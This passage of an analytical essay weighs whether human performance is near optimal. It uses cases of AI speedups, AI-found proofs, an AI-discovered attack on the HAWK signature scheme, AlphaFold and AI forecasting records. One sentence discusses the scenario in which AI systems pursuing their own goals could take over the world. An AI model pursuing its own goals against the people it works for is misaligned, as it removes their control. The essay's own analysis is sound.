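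In a fleet of a million machines, 0.7% is equivalent to 7,000 machines. Volume matters because finding an improvement costs roughly the same for a small operation as for a large one. If a better rule costs £1 million to develop and saves 0.7% of an operation's yearly costs, it pays for itself within a year only if those costs are more than about £143 million. But volume doesn't change the percentage. If every operation in the world saved 0.7%, the total would be a lot of money but a small change in how much people can produce.

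A larger percentage gain can be worth much less in a smaller operation. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that the logistics company FM Logistic used the system to improve its routing by 10.4%, saving more than 15,000 km a year. Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius (2026), in *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, explain that this is distance travelled by staff inside warehouses. At a walking pace of 5 km an hour, 15,000 km takes 3,000 hours, which is less than two full-time employees work in a year.

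The warehouse result also suggests that a company can put a lot of work into its routes and still be further from the best possible than it thinks. The company's chief information officer called the old routes "already highly optimized". If the 10.4% is a reduction in distance, the old routes were at least 11.6% longer than the shortest possible ones, about the same gap as the average WeChat player had on 24 cities.

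Google reported other large gains on mature systems in 2026. Its database Spanner writes more data to storage than users ask it to save, and AlphaEvolve reduced the ratio of data written to data users asked to save by 20%. AlphaEvolve also helped find ways to make compiled software take up nearly 9% less storage. Google sells AlphaEvolve and chooses which results to publish, so these figures don't show what a typical attempt achieves.

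The system's results on more than 50 mathematical problems are less selective. *AlphaEvolve*, its white paper, reports that it matched the best known answer in 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. The paper illustrates nine of the new records, and none beat the old one by more than 1.5%. One value fell from 0.380926 to 0.380924. The ceiling argument predicts small improvements like these, but they would also occur if AlphaEvolve were still far from the best possible answers.

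### When gains multiply

Suppose a factory makes a drug in ten steps, and each step yields 95.2% of what it could. Perfecting a single step would raise output by 5%. Because each step can use only what the previous one produced, the losses compound, and the factory ends up with 61% of the possible output. Perfecting all ten steps would multiply its output by 1.05¹⁰, or 1.63.

In many other tasks, the parts add up instead of multiplying. If each leg of a journey is 5% longer than necessary, the whole journey is also 5% longer than necessary, however many legs it has. Small gaps in the parts imply a large gap in the whole only when losses in one part reduce the input to the next.

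Branwen, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, suggests that intellectual achievement may depend on many factors multiplied together. If scientific output is the result of multiplying motivation, intelligence, creativity and other factors, a small improvement in each brings a large improvement in output. With five factors, being 10% better at each would give 1.61 times the output. This would also explain why achievements often have a roughly log-normal distribution, in which a few people accomplish far more than most. The arithmetic is only an illustration, because nobody has a scale that can measure creativity as 10% greater.

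Multiplication raises the limit on improvement but doesn't remove it, because each gap can be closed only once. If perfect work would raise the output of the first step by a fraction g₁, the second by g₂ and so on, the most it can multiply the total by is

(1 + g₁) × (1 + g₂) × … × (1 + gₙ).

A tenfold gain from gaps of 5% would require perfect performance at 48 steps. A defender of the ceiling argument can also reply that anyone who had measured the whole factory would have seen that output could rise by 63%. That is correct, but the defender then needs measurements of whole projects, and most of the human experiments measure single tasks.

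A small saving in multiplying tables of numbers can compound. In 1969 Volker Strassen published a method that, applied repeatedly, multiplies two 4 × 4 tables with 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that needs 48, or 2% fewer. A larger table can be divided into a 4 × 4 arrangement of smaller tables, and each of those can be divided again, with the same saving at each level. Tables with 1,024 rows and columns have five levels, so the new method uses (48/49)⁵ times as many multiplications, or nearly 10% fewer. The program may not run 10% faster, because computers also spend time on additions and moving data.

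### Reinvestment and faster improvement

Branwen also objects that the argument that small rewards have small consequences leaves out compound interest. A 1% return per round, reinvested for 100 rounds, multiplies a stake by about 2.7. The total gain can exceed any limit on the gain from a single round because each round starts with more than the last.

Reinvestment can turn one closed gap into a large difference. The company in the earlier example spends 96 to earn 100, and perfect planning could reduce its costs to 91.4. Suppose it spends all its revenue on the next round of production, and sales grow in proportion to spending. With its present planners it grows by 4.2% a round and is 2.3 times its original size after 20 rounds. With perfect planners it grows by 9.4% a round and ends up 6 times its original size, so closing a 5% gap once makes it about 2.7 times as large as it would otherwise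 have been.

This works only while the company can find customers for the extra output. Once it supplies the whole market, perfect planning is again worth 4.8% of its costs. The improvement also has to raise the growth rate, because a company that starts 1% larger than its rival and grows at the same rate will still be only 1% larger after 100 rounds.

On Noahpinion, Smith describes how AI could speed up the process of improvement. The German company Zeiss makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its tallest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith argues that nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small techniques spread among its employees. If a manufacturer recorded its workers and machines in enough detail, an AI could suggest many small changes, see which ones helped and quickly suggest more. The AI would need to handle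 a lot of data quickly, but it wouldn't have to be smarter than the employees.

Smith imagines every company improving its production processes five times faster than today. Lagging companies would catch up sooner, and leading ones could move ahead faster. But if a process has only 5% left to gain, working five times faster just brings that 5% sooner. For progress to stay faster, companies would have to keep finding new products and processes with plenty of room for improvement.

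### The same answers, sooner

WeChat players took 8.7 seconds on average to draw a tour of 24 cities. A computer that performs a billion steps a second would need nearly 10 seconds to find the shortest tour by the classic exact method from 1962. The computer's tour is better, but the computer is no faster on a single map. But a thousand such computers could solve a thousand maps in the same 10 seconds.

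On larger maps, a good heuristic is much faster than a person. At the players' pace of about a third of a second per city, someone would need more than eight hours just to tap all 81,998 Korean bars. Helsgaun's program found a nearly optimal tour of them in less than an hour.

The multiple is much bigger in software development. Bun, a set of tools for running and packaging JavaScript programs, consisted of 535,496 lines of code in the programming language Zig. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's AI model Claude to translate it into Rust, whose compiler catches many common memory errors. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the work took 11 days and cost around $165,000, with one engineer supervising up to about 64 copies of Claude at a time.

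Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. If so, the port was 33 times faster in calendar time and used about a hundredth of the engineers' time. The AI cost $55,000 for each year of engineering work it replaced.

Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and nobody did the port by hand for comparison. The result is easier to check than the estimate. The new version passed Bun's entire test suite on all six supported platforms, with no tests skipped or deleted. The developer Simon Willison also looked for evidence that Anthropic was using the new version, and found the version number of an unreleased Bun build inside an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool (Willison, 2026).

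The port improved Bun's quality much less than it shortened the work. In most of Sumner's speed tests, the new version was between 2% and 5% faster, mainly because Rust and C++ code can be optimised together. The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed, while the new version corrects 128 old ones. Some of those corrections made a large difference; for example, packaging the same project 2,000 times in a row used to take 6.7 gigabytes of memory and now takes 0.6.

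The team also did the port only because AI made it fast. Sumner says that without AI they would never have spent a year on it while other fixes and features waited, and would have kept correcting memory errors one at a time. Comparing only the quality of finished ports would miss this gain, because the team would not have made a port without AI.

### Fewer experiments for the same result

An AI can also save time by needing fewer experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended tasks in AI research, such as choosing training data or making a model resist harmful requests. An AI model or a human expert chose the experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI, the same for everyone, wrote and ran the code so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison.

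Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one high-end AI chip. At least two of the 24 human experts attempted each task, and each model was compared with the best human attempt on that task. If the expert needed 40 hours to reach a score that a model reached in 20, the model was twice as efficient. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with a human expert, including the expert's pay.

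Jaffe and Sherburn measured the quality of the final results separately, as improvement over a weak starting answer. The efficiency of the leading models in this field (how little computing they need) has doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, with no sign of acceleration.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks on which the best achievable score was far beyond what experts reach, so their results can't show how much headroom ordinary research tasks have. The tasks also had clear scores that were quick to compute. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. However, the experts had known the scoring method, and the drop could be due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn also found, in the attempts they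 reviewed, that the best experts were better than the models at telling real improvements from random variation.

### Minds that can be copied

According to Smith, the most obvious advantage of machine minds is that people can make more of them. The supply of human minds depends on birth rates, which nobody knows how to raise by much, whereas people can increase the supply of AI by building data centres and using the earnings from each to pay for the next. Smith therefore treats AI as physical capital, like machinery, and compares it to a way of manufacturing more land in any city. Each person could eventually direct many machines, even if none were smarter than a human expert.

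Copying also avoids most of the time and effort of training. Branwen notes that producing a world-class human Go player takes millions of children who try the game and more than 15 years of practice, while a program of the same strength needs only to be copied to another computer. If the number of AI workers doubled every year, there would be about a thousand times as many after ten years, even if their answers did not improve.

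A thousand copies don't necessarily do a thousand times the work of one. About two minutes into a large run, the copies of Claude in the Bun port were interfering with one another's unsaved changes, until Sumner banned the commands that caused the problem. Some work also has to happen in order. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that more computers allow more experiments at once, but running for longer allows more rounds of learning from earlier results. A researcher may learn less from ten thousand experiments on Monday than from a hundred a day for a week, if each day's choices depend on the previous day's results.

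### How the ceiling argument survives

A defender of the ceiling argument can accept all these cases, because the argument is about solution quality. If a planner's routes are 5% too long, running a million copies of it will produce more routes but won't make them any shorter.

But this defence limits the argument to the claim that a superintelligence would gain little by giving better answers on tasks that people already do almost perfectly. It doesn't follow that a superintelligence would change little overall, since an AI that did a year's work by three engineers in 11 days would change a software company even if its code were no better than theirs. To predict small consequences, the defender needs a separate reason why speed and numbers wouldn't matter much.

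### Work that faster thinking cannot shorten

Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, provides one such reason. If a fraction p of a project can be made s times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If thinking takes up half the time, even infinitely fast thinking only halves the project's length.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking takes no time |
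|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 times | 1.05 times | 1.05 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Google's AlphaEvolve shows the same effect in practice. It achieved a 23% speedup in one important part of the program that trains Google's Gemini models, but total training time fell by only 1%. That part must have taken up about 5% of training time, so even reducing its time to zero would shorten training by only about 5%. Gemini models also power AlphaEvolve, so the system helped speed up the training of its own successors. For these gains to compound, each new version would have to find another saving elsewhere in the program.

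The Bun port had similar limits. At their fastest, the copies of Claude wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that rate, the million lines in the finished change would take 13 hours, or about 5% of the 11 days. The rest of the time went on fixing errors, running tests and cleaning up the code. A faster AI could have shortened much of this, but not the tests that took more than a minute each or the delays when the computer ran out of disk space.

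Amdahl's law limits how much faster a single project can finish when part of it takes as long as before, but it doesn't limit how many projects can run at once. If a drug takes six months to design and six months to test, instant design still leaves six months of testing, but a company with enough laboratories and volunteers could test a hundred drugs in that time. Copies of an AI could design all of them, but couldn't supply the laboratories or volunteers.

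Better thinking can also shorten the time spent on experiments. In a project that spends half its time on thinking and half on experiments, instant thinking doubles the speed. If the AI also chose experiments as efficiently as Opus 5.5 did in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the experiments would take 1/2.3 of the time and the whole project would be 4.6 times faster. This extra gain requires some room for improvement in how scientists choose experiments, so a defender who had shown that they already choose almost perfectly could rule it out.

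### Results that take a whole society

Grace doubts that one very intelligent machine could achieve what takes a large organisation of people. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, whereas an ordinary person today can order drinks from other continents. The difference comes from knowledge that many people have built up and shared, and from their ability to coordinate. A machine twice as clever as any person could therefore buy more of what society already produces, but it would not have technology twice as good as everyone else's.

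Grace's example is the Manhattan Project, which employed about a hundred thousand people to build the first atomic bombs. The work took several years even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann, one of the most brilliant scientists of the century. People who expect a slightly superhuman machine to invent better weapons by itself are comparing it with a single person rather than with the large workforce that such weapons required.

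One answer to this is to run many copies, and Grace accepts that many AI systems together could make great progress. Sumner's estimate implies that 64 copies of Claude did the work of about 100 engineers. At that rate, 64,000 copies could match 100,000 people, for about $5.5 billion a year. This is probably far too optimistic for most large projects. The copies that ported Bun had an existing program to imitate and a huge set of tests that exposed their mistakes. Large projects can also need a lot of physical labour, as the Manhattan Project did to build and run its factories. Smith expects robots to make physical labour as easy to multiply as thinking, but that would require building the robots first.

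Grace therefore separates the total amount of AI labour from the intelligence of each system. Systems that together were only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably couldn't take over the world, while systems together as capable as a million human civilisations probably could. In between, much depends on how much of the systems' work serves their own goals rather than the tasks people give them.

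## Problems people have not solved or cannot perceive

Speed and extra copies help only with work that some person or program can already do. The optimality gap is similarly limited, because calculating it requires both a person's answer and the best one. If nobody has proved a theorem, there is no human answer to compare. Evidence about human gaps therefore leaves out tasks on which people have made no progress, although these may have the most room for improvement.

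A proof also differs from a delivery route in that one false step can make the whole proof worthless, while a driver with a poor route still delivers the parcels. Mathematicians who have spent ten years on an open problem usually can't tell whether they are one idea away from solving it or a hundred, and the statement they are trying to prove may even be false.

### A belief that lasted 27 years

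The Exponential Time Hypothesis turned out to be false. It concerns 3-SAT, which uses the same kind of statements as MAX-3SAT ("A is true, or B is true, or C is false") but asks whether all of them can be true at once. Checking every way of setting n letters takes 2ⁿ steps. The fastest known method took about 1.307ⁿ, according to *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, a record of the problem's status in August 2026. At a billion steps a second, ignoring constant factors, that cuts the time for 100 letters from 40 trillion years to seven minutes, but the time still doubles with every two or three letters added.

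Since 1.307 is about 2^0.386, the record can also be written as 2^(cn) with c = 0.386. Researchers had been lowering c for decades. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed that no method could lower c beyond some value above zero. In the course notes *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting*, Beame (2024) calls a conjecture of this kind reasonable because more than 50 years of effort had barely improved on brute force for problems like this.

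The belief that a problem has no fast solution relies heavily on people's failure to find one. Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) reproduces a draft from two years earlier on why people believe conjectures about hardness. The first reason it gives for believing P ≠ NP is that many people had looked for a fast method and not found one, with the comment "This is not mathematical evidence but it is worth noting." The second is that a fast method for 3-SAT would give fast methods for every problem in NP. Some other popular conjectures have no comparable support, which the draft describes as regrettable.

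In October 2026 OpenAI published a method for 3-SAT whose running time, as Fortnow explained on Computational Complexity, is roughly

2^(n × log log n / √(log n)),

ignoring constant factors. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so there is no lowest possible c. It shrinks so slowly, however, that on any input a computer could store the method is only an exhaustive search, as Szeider calculated. The refutation therefore changed what people know about hard problems but not what they can compute.

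Anthropic found a similar method independently. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) states that an internal Claude model discovered the core algorithm on 16 October without human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens, or about ten million words. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to make the paper clearer. The website that hosts the paper labels the level of human understanding as "some parts".

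Both companies also produced Lean versions of their proofs. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that Lean checks that a conclusion follows from its definitions, but people still have to check that the definitions describe the intended problem. OpenAI's Lean version proves a slightly slower running time than its paper does, but one still fast enough to refute the hypothesis. Szeider checked the formal statement against the intended one and found it correct.

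### Success on problems people had failed to solve

The refutation followed a much larger release on 6 October, when OpenAI published solutions to 372 open problems. One of them concerns colouring every point of a plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. For nearly 70 years, mathematicians knew only that this takes at least four colours and at most seven. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey showed that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points, which Jaan Parts later reduced to 509.

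OpenAI then ruled out five colours by showing that any colouring with five would imply a better-behaved one, in which the coloured regions can in a certain sense be measured, and that no such colouring exists. Mathematicians had studied measurable colourings before, but had not used them to reach a conclusion about all colourings. Gasarch (2026), in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were*, had expected the proof to be a cleverer search for a bigger network.

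Computational Complexity reports that the AI solved fewer than 10% of the problems it received, so if the 372 were all its successes, it received more than 3,700. Open problems are also a biased sample, because a problem stays open only while people fail to solve it, which means people's score on the list is always zero. OpenAI's results show that more was possible than people had achieved, but they can't measure how much better the AI is than people at mathematics in general. The experiments with tours and knapsacks have the opposite bias, because people could at least attempt every task.

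When nobody knows the best possible answer, the room for improvement can also turn out to be smaller than it looked. The LessWrong commenter who doubted rapid self-improvement in 2011 used the example of computing the determinant of an n-by-n table of numbers. The best method took about n^2.4 steps, and the only known lower limit was n². Multiplying two such tables has the same exponent. Computational Complexity's *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) records that Google DeepMind lowered the exponent to 2.37117 in August 2026 and OpenAI lowered it to 2.25 in October. In November OpenAI proved that 2.25 is optimal for arithmetic circuits, the standard model of such calculations. For tables with 1,000 rows, ignoring constant factors, the method known in August could have been up to 13 times slower than the best possible. The proof showed that it was only about 2.3 times slower,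 so the commenter was closer to being right than anyone could have known at the time.

### An attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer confirm who sent a message, and forging one should take an impossible amount of work. HAWK was a proposed signature scheme meant to resist both quantum and ordinary computers. By July 2026, it had withstood two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. That month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) announced an attack that roughly halves HAWK's effective key strength. The AI model Claude Mythos Preview found the attack in 60 hours, and *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms* (Constantin, 2026) puts the cost at about $100,000.

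Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and n bits means an attacker needs about 2ⁿ steps. *LLMs won't break symmetric crypto* (Aumasson, 2026) gives estimates for HAWK-512, a version designed for real use. The table converts these estimates into the time an attacker would need at a billion billion steps a second.

| HAWK-512 | Key strength | Time to break |
|---|---|---|
| Design target | 128 bits | 11 trillion years |
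| After the attack, at most | 108 bits | 10 million years |
| After the attack, speculative estimate | 81 bits | 28 days |

Both estimates are above 64 bits, so the halving seems to describe how the attack behaves as keys get longer rather than its exact effect on this version. A drop from 128 bits to 108 is 16%, but it makes the attacker's work about a million times smaller.

A million-fold improvement in an attack doesn't help someone forge a signature if the work would still take 10 million years. The model recovered a complete key only for HAWK-256, a deliberately weak version that HAWK's designers had provided as a challenge. This took 3 hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, according to SC Media's *AI model discovers cryptographic weaknesses in HAWK and AES* (2026). The partial result was still enough for HAWK's designers to withdraw its candidacy the next day, as PostQuantum.com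 reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). The cryptographer Matthew Green explains that doubling the key size could restore HAWK's security but would make it less efficient, and efficiency was the main reason to choose it over other schemes.

The attack on HAWK doesn't seem to have been beyond human ability. Green (2026), in *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*, notes that it extends well-known tools and involves no fundamentally new mathematics. The experts who reviewed HAWK could have found the attack but did not.

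The same model made much less progress against AES, the most widely used cipher. It made an attack on a version with seven rounds of scrambling, rather than the full ten, 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack is still impractical. Aumasson thinks the absence of a stronger attack may be the more significant result. Designers of such ciphers remove every symmetry and pattern that would allow a simpler description, so a more intelligent attacker has little to exploit. HAWK, by contrast, has a mathematical structure, and the attack on it used a symmetry that nobody had noticed.

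Aumasson also predicted that language models would not break any established scheme. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms, so the public can't yet tell whether ciphers like AES are among them.

### Patterns that disappear when you look at part of them

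People knew what they were looking for in HAWK and 3-SAT, but they can also miss a regularity because it involves too many things at once. Suppose a machine has ten switches, each set to 0 or 1 by a coin toss, and a lamp that lights when the number of ones is odd. Whether a number is odd or even is called its parity. Somebody who sees all ten switches can predict the lamp every time, but somebody who sees only nine will be right just 50% of the time, because the tenth is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and changing it always changes the result.

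People's failure to predict something is not enough to show that nobody could predict it. An investigator who tested every switch separately, then every pair, and so on up to every group of nine, would find no connection with the lamp. The investigator might conclude that the lamp is random and put the irreducible error at 50%. But the ten switches together determine the lamp, and the records contain all ten, so the irreducible error is zero.

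Parity is an extreme case. In most real data, looking at part of the pattern helps at least a little, so people have somewhere to start.

### Protein structures

Towell gives protein folding as an example of a pattern too wide for human thought. A protein is a chain of up to thousands of amino acids, and its shape depends on how they all pull on one another. Predicting the shape from the order of the amino acids was an open problem for about 50 years.

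Researchers can measure the room for improvement in protein structure prediction because experiments reveal a protein's true shape. In CASP, a contest held every two years since 1994, teams predict structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published. The score, GDT, is roughly the percentage of amino acids in the right place, and about 90 is comparable to the accuracy of an experiment. On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from, the best team's median score was around 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold reached just under 60 in 2018, and a redesigned version scored 87 in 2020, with a median of 92.4 over all the proteins. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a typical error of 0.96 ångströms in the position of the protein's backbone, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with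 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

By 2022 DeepMind and its partners had published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, nearly all those catalogued by scientists. In 2024 AlphaFold 3 extended these predictions to proteins bound to DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. In one standard test it placed about three-quarters of the small molecules within 2 ångströms of their true position. Proteins that change shape or have no fixed shape are still harder to predict.

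Defenders of the ceiling argument would have avoided this error if they had looked at the CASP scores, since 40 out of 100 is far below the best possible score. The teams that scored 40 had supercomputers and decades of biochemistry to draw on.

Pairs of amino acids carry a great deal of information about how a protein folds, though, so Towell's explanation of AlphaFold's success goes too far. Towell argues that the important information lies in thousands of simultaneous interactions and that splitting the problem into small groups of variables would destroy it, which would make folding like the ten switches. But if two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a matching mutation in the other, so comparing the same protein across many species shows which parts are probably close together. Biologists knew this before AlphaFold, which relies heavily on it. AlphaFold also learned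 from about 170,000 structures that experimenters had spent half a century determining.

### Regularities that nobody can state

Smith suggests on Noahpinion that much of the world may follow "cloud laws", his term for causal regularities that a machine can use but that are too complex and diffuse for a person to grasp intuitively or explain to someone else. His example is language. Linguists and computer scientists spent decades looking for simple principles behind it and made little progress. Language models now write fluently, but nobody can say exactly how they do it. Smith wonders whether economies, societies, plasmas and turbulent air might also follow such laws and not be truly chaotic.

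Language supports only half of the idea. People can't state its rules completely, but they can perceive them, since every child learns to use them. Protein folding fits better, because people can neither state a simple rule for it nor guess the shapes by intuition. For economics and turbulence, Smith gives no results and presents cloud laws as a possibility. Researchers could test this by checking whether a model predicts new cases much better than the best simple theory, as CASP did for proteins.

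If cloud laws are common, measurements of how far humans fall short of optimal performance would miss them. People compare their performance with the best they can imagine, so a field that looks random may seem to have no room for improvement.

### What a notebook adds

Chollet would reply that people can get most of a machine's advantages in memory and speed from tools. Towell answers that a notebook can store 500 variables, but a person can consciously relate only about seven at a time. However good the notes are, the person can't see a pattern that involves all 500 variables and doesn't appear in any group of seven.

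The lamp shows why this isn't quite right. A person can find the parity of 500 switches by going down a written list and changing a single mark from "even" to "odd" or back at every 1. They take all 500 switches into account but only have to keep one thing in mind. More generally, someone with paper and enough time can carry out any calculation that a computer can, including AlphaFold's. AlphaFold has about 93 million adjustable numbers. Multiplying by each of them once, at one multiplication a second, would take about three years, and a real prediction uses many of them repeatedly.

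Finding an unknown pattern is harder than calculating a known one. Suppose the lamp depends on ten of the 500 switches and nobody knows which. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁰ possible groups of ten, and a computer testing a billion a second would need nearly 8,000 years to try them all. But each observation gives an equation about which switches matter, and with slightly more than 500 observations, a version of school algebra will usually find the ten. This takes tens of millions of simple steps, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. A person who knows the method can therefore find a pattern they could not see by looking at the data.

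If the lamp also gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the algebra fails, because combining equations combines their errors. Researchers have spent decades looking for a fast method for large problems of this kind, and cryptographers have based codes on their difficulty. So a very wide pattern can be easy for anyone with the right method, or hard for both people and machines.

Pictures also help. WeChat players took in 24 cities at a glance, far more than seven, and Towell accepts that unconscious perception has no such narrow limit. A mechanic may sense that an engine is about to fail without being able to say why. But in the Purdue experiment, people's tours became much worse when distance on the screen no longer matched cost, so a picture helps most when it shows the relationships that matter. With 500 variables, people may need to know the pattern already to choose such a picture.

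Smith argues against Chollet that people can divide a problem among themselves, but each has to understand a part and then explain it to the others in words. A pattern that is lost when simplified this way may be beyond even a large team. Yet Smith's own example of Zeiss, the mirror maker, shows that an organisation can use a pattern that none of its members could put into words, although building up that knowledge may take decades.

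Towell also appeals to the No Free Lunch theorem, which implies that no learning method is best on every possible problem. Towell concludes that human minds must be poor at problems unlike those our ancestors faced. But the theorem averages over all conceivable problems, most of which have no pattern and will never come up. It also applies to AI, so it can't show which real problems people are bad at, whereas CASP scores can.

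### Not found, or not findable

People built AlphaFold and the models that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. If everything a machine does counts as people using tools, then nothing it does is beyond people, and no result could disprove Chollet's claim. A more useful question is whether people can find a result themselves, or at least understand it afterwards.

They could understand this one quickly. Within days of OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali each posted a proof designed to be simpler. A month later, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an 18-page elementary proof. In *An elementary refutation of ETH*, Cook (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own, although they used ChatGPT extensively to learn about the problem, explore definitions and formalise sketches.

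Human proofs are often hard to follow at first too. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow describes checking every step of an important proof as a student in 1985 and still having no intuition for why it worked. Fortnow gained that intuition only years later, when writing a different version with Sophie Laplante. So people may eventually be able to explain a proof that they can't explain yet.

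But simplifying a proof is much easier than finding one. O'Donnell and Kintali already knew that the hypothesis was false and had a working method. For the previous 27 years, researchers had neither advantage, and many based their own results on the hypothesis. The simpler proofs show that people can understand the refutation, but not how long they would have needed to find it without AI, perhaps five years or a hundred.

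The right comparison depends on the question. If a drug company wants to know what a new model would add, it should compare the model with its chemists and the software they already use. For protein structures in 2016, that comparison would have shown enormous room for improvement. By late 2021, any biologist could run AlphaFold and so predict structures as well as it did. Chollet's point about tools had become true of biologists since 2016 because they had a new tool, with no change in their brains.

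Barak and Edelman argue that judging whether an AI acting on its own would have an advantage over people requires comparing it with people who have AI too. Those people need access to similar systems and the ability to judge what the systems produce. People could check the results in all these cases, because Lean could verify the proofs, the attack on HAWK-256 recovered a real key, and experiments could confirm a protein's shape. Access was less equal. Green notes that Claude Mythos Preview was still unreleased when Anthropic published the attack, so HAWK's designers had no ordinary way to test their own scheme with it first.

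## Forecasting and persuasion as tests of the argument

The outcome of an election or war shows who was right, but not how confident the best possible forecaster would have been beforehand, so forecasting lacks the kind of check that biochemists had for protein structures. Researchers can instead watch whether AI systems catch up with the best human forecasters and then more or less stop improving, as they should if people already forecast about as well as possible.

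### Two predictions from April 2025

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) drew testable predictions from the ceiling argument. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute identifies speed as an important human limitation and the reason programs beat people so thoroughly at chess. But most real work doesn't need very fast reactions or long calculations. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow tool for the fast part and leave people in charge of the rest.

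Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect AI to far surpass people at relatively few real-world cognitive tasks. They think that in many others, most of the remaining error is irreducible because the events are partly random, and that human performance is "essentially near that limit". They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people in two such areas. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the people work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

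The forecasting prediction is testable because Narayanan and Kapoor allow the humans only simple tools, not the AI they are compared with. But they say they haven't decided how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as poor calibration (saying 90% about things that happen 80% of the time). They also don't specify how large a lead would count as "meaningfully" better, so a small AI lead wouldn't establish whether the prediction had failed.

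Much of the essay's argument depends on these predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI will be far easier to control if it isn't much more capable than people who use AI, especially if it also can't persuade people to harm themselves.

### Irreducible error and the Brier score

Forecasters usually give probabilities, which are commonly graded with the Brier score. This is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over many questions, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always gives the true outcome 100% scores 0. Always saying 50% scores 0.25.

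Suppose events of a certain kind happen 70% of the time, given everything known beforehand. A forecaster who says 70% scores 0.3², or 0.09, when the event happens and 0.7², or 0.49, when it doesn't. The expected score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21, and no other forecast does better on average. In general, if the true probability is p and the forecaster says q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

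The first part is the irreducible error, and the second is the forecaster's own mistake. Saying 80% when the true probability is 70% gives an expected score of 0.22 instead of 0.21. So a forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points on every question of this kind is still within 5% of the best possible score. The percentage gap looks small partly because the irreducible error is so large, as with tours that all include the same long drive from the depot.

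That amount depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose 70% of the bills that leave a parliamentary committee become law. A journalist with good contacts can sort them into two equal groups, one where each bill has a 95% chance and one where each has a 45% chance. The journalist's best expected score is the average of 0.95 × 0.05 and 0.45 × 0.55, or about 0.15, while readers who know only the overall rate can't do better than 0.21. An aide who knew how every member intended to vote could get close to zero. New information lowers the best expected score by the variance of the new probabilities, which here is 0.25², or 0.0625.

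Prediction market prices show the same thing on a smaller scale. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared two prices, ten days apart, for each of 3,175 questions from markets and similar forecasting sites. The later prices were more accurate, with a Brier score 9% lower (0.0767, down from 0.0843), because more had become known.

Human forecasting records therefore show how well people did with the information and time they had, not how inherently unpredictable elections or wars are. An AI could do better by judging the same evidence more accurately, which shrinks the second part of the formula. It could also read far more than a person has time for, which can lower the first part too.

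### The record so far

Metaculus, a forecasting website, has compared AI systems with professional forecasters since 2024. Developers enter bots, and a team of ten professionals answers some of the same questions. In the spring 2026 round, one question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter, and another was whether OpenAI would file to go public by mid-March. Metaculus hid the professionals' answers from the bots. It chose the ten bots that did best on other questions, combined their forecasts and compared this bot team with the professionals.

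The scores use logarithms. On a yes-or-no question, a team that gave the true outcome 61% would score about 20 points more than a team that gave it 50%. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, lists the bot team's average score against the professionals in each round:

| Round | Bot team's score per question |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
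| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

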